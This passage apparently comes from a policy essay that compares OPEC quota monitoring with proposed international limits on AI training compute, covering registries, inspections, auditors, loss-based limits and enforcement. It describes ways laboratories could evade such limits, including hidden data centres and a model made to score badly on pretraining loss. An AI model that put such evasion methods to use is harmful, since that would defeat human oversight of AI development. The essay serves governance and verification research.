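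*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that ambiguities like these create loopholes in laws that already use compute thresholds. It calls for accounting standards that reduce gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. OPEC never had to deal with the second problem, which arises for AI if compute used to test a model for dangerous behaviour counts towards the limit. A laboratory can then free up compute for training by testing less.

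*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for something like a compute quota. Companies would log and classify every workload and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The limit would apply to "capabilities" work, including experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Serving customers wouldn't count toward the limit unless the company trained on the results.

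Larsen and Dean admit that there are many edge cases, but say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with the compute it leaves out. The test is sensible, but auditors would have to apply it case by case. OPEC's experience suggests that it is better to name the borderline cases and settle each one before anyone knows which laboratory will benefit.

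### Baselines and exemptions

Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities work, and they consider a cap of 15%. If the company has 1 million H100-equivalents, the cap cuts its compute for this work from 640,000 to 150,000. But because the cap is a percentage, the amount of compute it allows grows as the company adds chips. If the company triples its chips every year, it can use 640,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities work again in about 16 months. Larsen and Dean expect the cap to delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by only about a year, and want governments to use that year to prepare stronger measures.

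A fixed allowance wouldn't grow in this way. But basing it on the chips each laboratory already has would reward adding chips before the talks, as OPEC's capacity-based baselines reward drilling. Basing it on past training would reward the laboratories that had trained the most. The parties could reduce both incentives by choosing a reference date that has already passed, although newer laboratories would object, as the UAE did in 2021.

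Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests auctioning risk-weighted compute permits under an overall cap. An auction needs no baseline, so nobody gains a larger allowance by building early. It would favour the richest companies, but the proceeds would be public money, which Christoph would spend partly on AI infrastructure and audits in emerging economies.

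Smaller developers and universities have a good case for an exemption, because they use little compute and checking them would cost a lot. The agreement should state the size at which the exemption ends, because a developer with 5,000 chips that triples its stock each year will have 135,000 after three years. OPEC's failure to say when Libya's exemption should end shows how awkward it is to set a limit after granting the exemption.

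Military users are harder to exempt safely. Governments would resist inspections of their military sites the most, and rivals would worry most about those same sites. A government could also let a favoured laboratory train models on exempt chips. The parties could at least require exempt users to declare how many chips they have, so that everyone knows how much compute is outside the limit.

### What registries, inspections and chip records would add

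For a single training run, the outside estimate worked out earlier could be wrong by a factor of 2.9 in either direction, taken here as a 90% range. If the other parties acted only on estimates above 2.9 times the limit, they would falsely accuse a laboratory exactly at its limit 5% of the time, but they would catch a laboratory that used twice its limit only about 28% of the time. If they knew what share of its chips the laboratory had used for the run, the factor would fall to 1.8. They could then lower the threshold to 1.8 times the limit, with the same rate of false accusations, and catch the laboratory about 62% of the time.

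Inside access could supply that missing number. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, most of them from 2025. The counts below are theirs:

| Measure | Proposals with it (of eight) | What it adds to outside estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and locations | 7 | The owner and site of each registered chip | Unregistered chips and remote users |
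| On-site inspectors | 7 | How many chips a site has and whether they are running | Undeclared sites |
| Power and network measurements at the site | 4 | Signs of whether chips are training or serving customers | Training disguised as other work |
| Verification mechanisms on the chip | 4 | A record of what each chip has done | Older chips without the feature |
| Rerunning declared workloads | 3 | A check on the declared size of a run | Undeclared runs |

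*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. This would help counter smuggling, since a missing chip would have a last known owner, but it wouldn't reveal a laboratory that rents registered chips over the internet.

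Inspections could reveal how chips are used. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which parties would accept continuous verification of chip use at declared sites, through some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on the chips. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. Continuous monitoring avoids a weakness of OPEC's 1988 audit, in which a government that knew the inspection date could briefly reduce output. Parties could still promise access and then refuse it, as OPEC members did in 1985, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a violation.

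New chips are easier to track than new oil because chip production depends on a few companies, while oil wells have no comparable bottleneck. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

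The danger from a hidden site depends on how low the limit is. Four of the eight proposals specify a maximum size for a training run. The times in the table assume that the hidden chips achieve 35% of their peak rate:

| Limit (operations) | Proposals | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 10^25 | 1 | 17 days | 40 hours |
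| 10^27 | 2 | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |

A stricter limit needs much better detection. To exceed a limit of 10^27, a laboratory would need a site large enough to be hard to hide, although Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined state could conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site that satellites might miss could exceed a limit of 10^24 over a weekend.

### Who chooses the measurers

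OPEC's members choose the firms that estimate their output and can remove a firm whose figures they dislike. AI companies are starting from a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although banks don't choose their supervisors.

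METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, which is more than OPEC's secondary sources do, but readers of METR's report have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

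Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. OPEC hardly faces this difficulty, because knowing how much oil Iraq pumps doesn't help Kuwait pump more. One solution might be to give several estimators the full evidence but have each separately publish only its compute totals. If a body other than the laboratories appointed the estimators for fixed terms, no laboratory could drop one because it disliked an estimate.

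President Trump and leading AI companies agreed an accord in September 2026 that includes independent audits but is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If the board could appoint auditors, it could make them more independent of the companies, though not of the government.

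### Why compute is a weaker measure than barrels

A barrel of a given crude yields about as much petrol from one year to the next, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of this improvement, which put it at roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

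These rates determine how long a fixed limit remains useful. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If a model takes 10^27 operations to train today, the table shows how soon such a site could train an equally capable one:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after a year | Time until the hidden site is enough |
|---|---|---|
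| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 9 months |

To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties to an AI agreement would have to lower the compute limit every year. They may find this harder than OPEC's members find cutting production, and those members struggle to agree even when the price has fallen and the need for a cut is clear.

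Ranking models by training compute can even put a less capable model ahead of a more capable one. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

OpenAI's chief scientist has therefore suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*):

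loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to each next piece of text)

A lower pretraining loss means that a model makes better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss in the data OpenAI released fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Negotiators who had relied on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated what laboratories could build by the end of 2026.

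OpenAI may also have used much more compute, so the jump alone doesn't show that compute is a poor measure. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and unused compute at once. METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence against compute as a measure. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The size of the acceleration is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

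Limiting loss has its own weaknesses. Loss measures only pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier (Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*). If the same is true at leading laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve their rate of progress.

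A laboratory could also evade a limit on pre-training loss by making a capable model score badly. For example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite loss on any text containing Z, however capable it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses this example to argue that auditors would have to look for subtler tricks too, but it still supports a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement.

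Compute limits still have some effect on algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements lowered loss by more when developers used more compute, so a laboratory under a compute limit would gain less from them. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas. The parties could therefore limit compute and review the limit often, using capability tests and loss to decide how far to lower it.

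### Repayment and punishment after a model exists

When an OPEC member exceeds its quota and later cuts production to compensate, the cut at least partly offsets the extra oil. A laboratory that exceeds its compute limit by 5 × 10^26 operations could leave its chips idle until it had forgone the same number, but it would still have the model it had trained. It could also have used the model to write training data or speed up its research in the meantime.

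Deleting the model would come closer to making up for the breach, but inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy. A more practical remedy might be to bar the laboratory from using or selling the model until the other laboratories had caught up, with inspectors monitoring its chips. Under either remedy, the laboratory would keep everything its researchers had learned.

A company that complies also builds up something like an oil producer's spare capacity. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company could raise its capabilities work from 15% to 64% of its compute without buying more chips. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn that algorithmic discoveries would also accumulate under a limit on loss, so a company that broke the limit could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without it.

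The earlier condition for deterrence shows why this matters. Suppose that each period is a quarter, and that a laboratory again earns 10 by complying (C) and 15 while cheating unnoticed (D). Epoch AI published its estimates for the end of 2025 about three quarters later. The table gives the lowest δ, the weight on the next period's income, at which a laboratory would comply:

| What the cheater earns once caught (P) | Detection after one quarter | Detection after three quarters |
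|---|---|---|
| 4, as in the oil example | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 9, because it keeps the model | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 10 or more | Never complies | Never complies |

If a laboratory sees a 10% chance each quarter that AI will change enough to make the agreement irrelevant, its quarterly δ is at most 0.9. If P is 9, prompt inspections could deter it from cheating, but late estimates wouldn't. Slow statistics mattered much less in oil, because the monthly δ was close to 1 and punishment could take away most of the cheater's gain. If a forbidden model is valuable enough to make P as high as C, the parties have to stop the training run before it finishes. A long run gives inspectors time to do that.

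OPEC's usual punishment for overproduction, a price war, is also a poor model for AI agreements. Saudi Arabia paid heavily for its price wars, but it could end them by cutting output. If laboratories respond to a violation by racing to train larger models, they add to the risk that the agreement was meant to reduce, and none of them can undo that afterwards. Like the cartel members in Green and Porter's model, they might also start a race when nobody had cheated. A rival that saw the loss of OpenAI's models fall seven times faster could suspect a secret training run, even though accumulated research might explain the change.

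Cutting off a violator's supply of new chips would be safer because it would hurt the violator without adding to anyone's capabilities. It would also be more feasible than an oil embargo because so few companies make advanced chips. But it would take time to work, since it wouldn't affect the chips a laboratory already had. Koopmanschap and Barten don't settle what should follow a violation, which is the question OPEC has handled worst.

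### Objections to the comparison

OPEC limits output to raise its members' income, whereas an AI agreement would aim to reduce danger. This difference matters less for monitoring than it seems, because a party that benefits from breaking a rule has a reason to hide the violation, whatever the rule is for. The motives can also overlap. Divergent Compute accepts that there are genuine security reasons to delay releases but argues that delays still limit supply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it proposed to slow it down.

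A laboratory that believes a dangerous model could harm everyone, including itself, gains less from cheating on an AI agreement than an oil exporter gains from exceeding its quota. But a laboratory has as much reason to cheat as any OPEC member if it thinks the danger is exaggerated or trusts only itself to handle it.

OPEC+ also has many members, while only a handful of laboratories lead in AI. Violations would be harder to overlook in such a small group, but each laboratory would also have more to lose if a single rival got ahead. According to Lawfare, a 2023 call for laboratories to pause training for six months changed nothing because none could be confident that the others would follow.

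Unlike oil, AI capability has no public price. But the oil price was never much help in detecting overproduction, because weak demand also lowers it. Public tests of AI models are similarly ambiguous, and they come only after a laboratory has trained the model.

The legal objection is stronger, because OPEC's members are sovereign states that face no antitrust court at home, while American companies that agreed to limit their output could break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between laboratories are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits and embedded evaluators.

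AI laboratories under such a law would be more like the Texan oil producers whose regulator OPEC copied than like OPEC's own members, because the government could inspect the laboratories without their consent and fine them for violations. The law wouldn't help enforce an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. With no court above them, each would have to decide for itself whether the other was complying and what to do if it wasn't.
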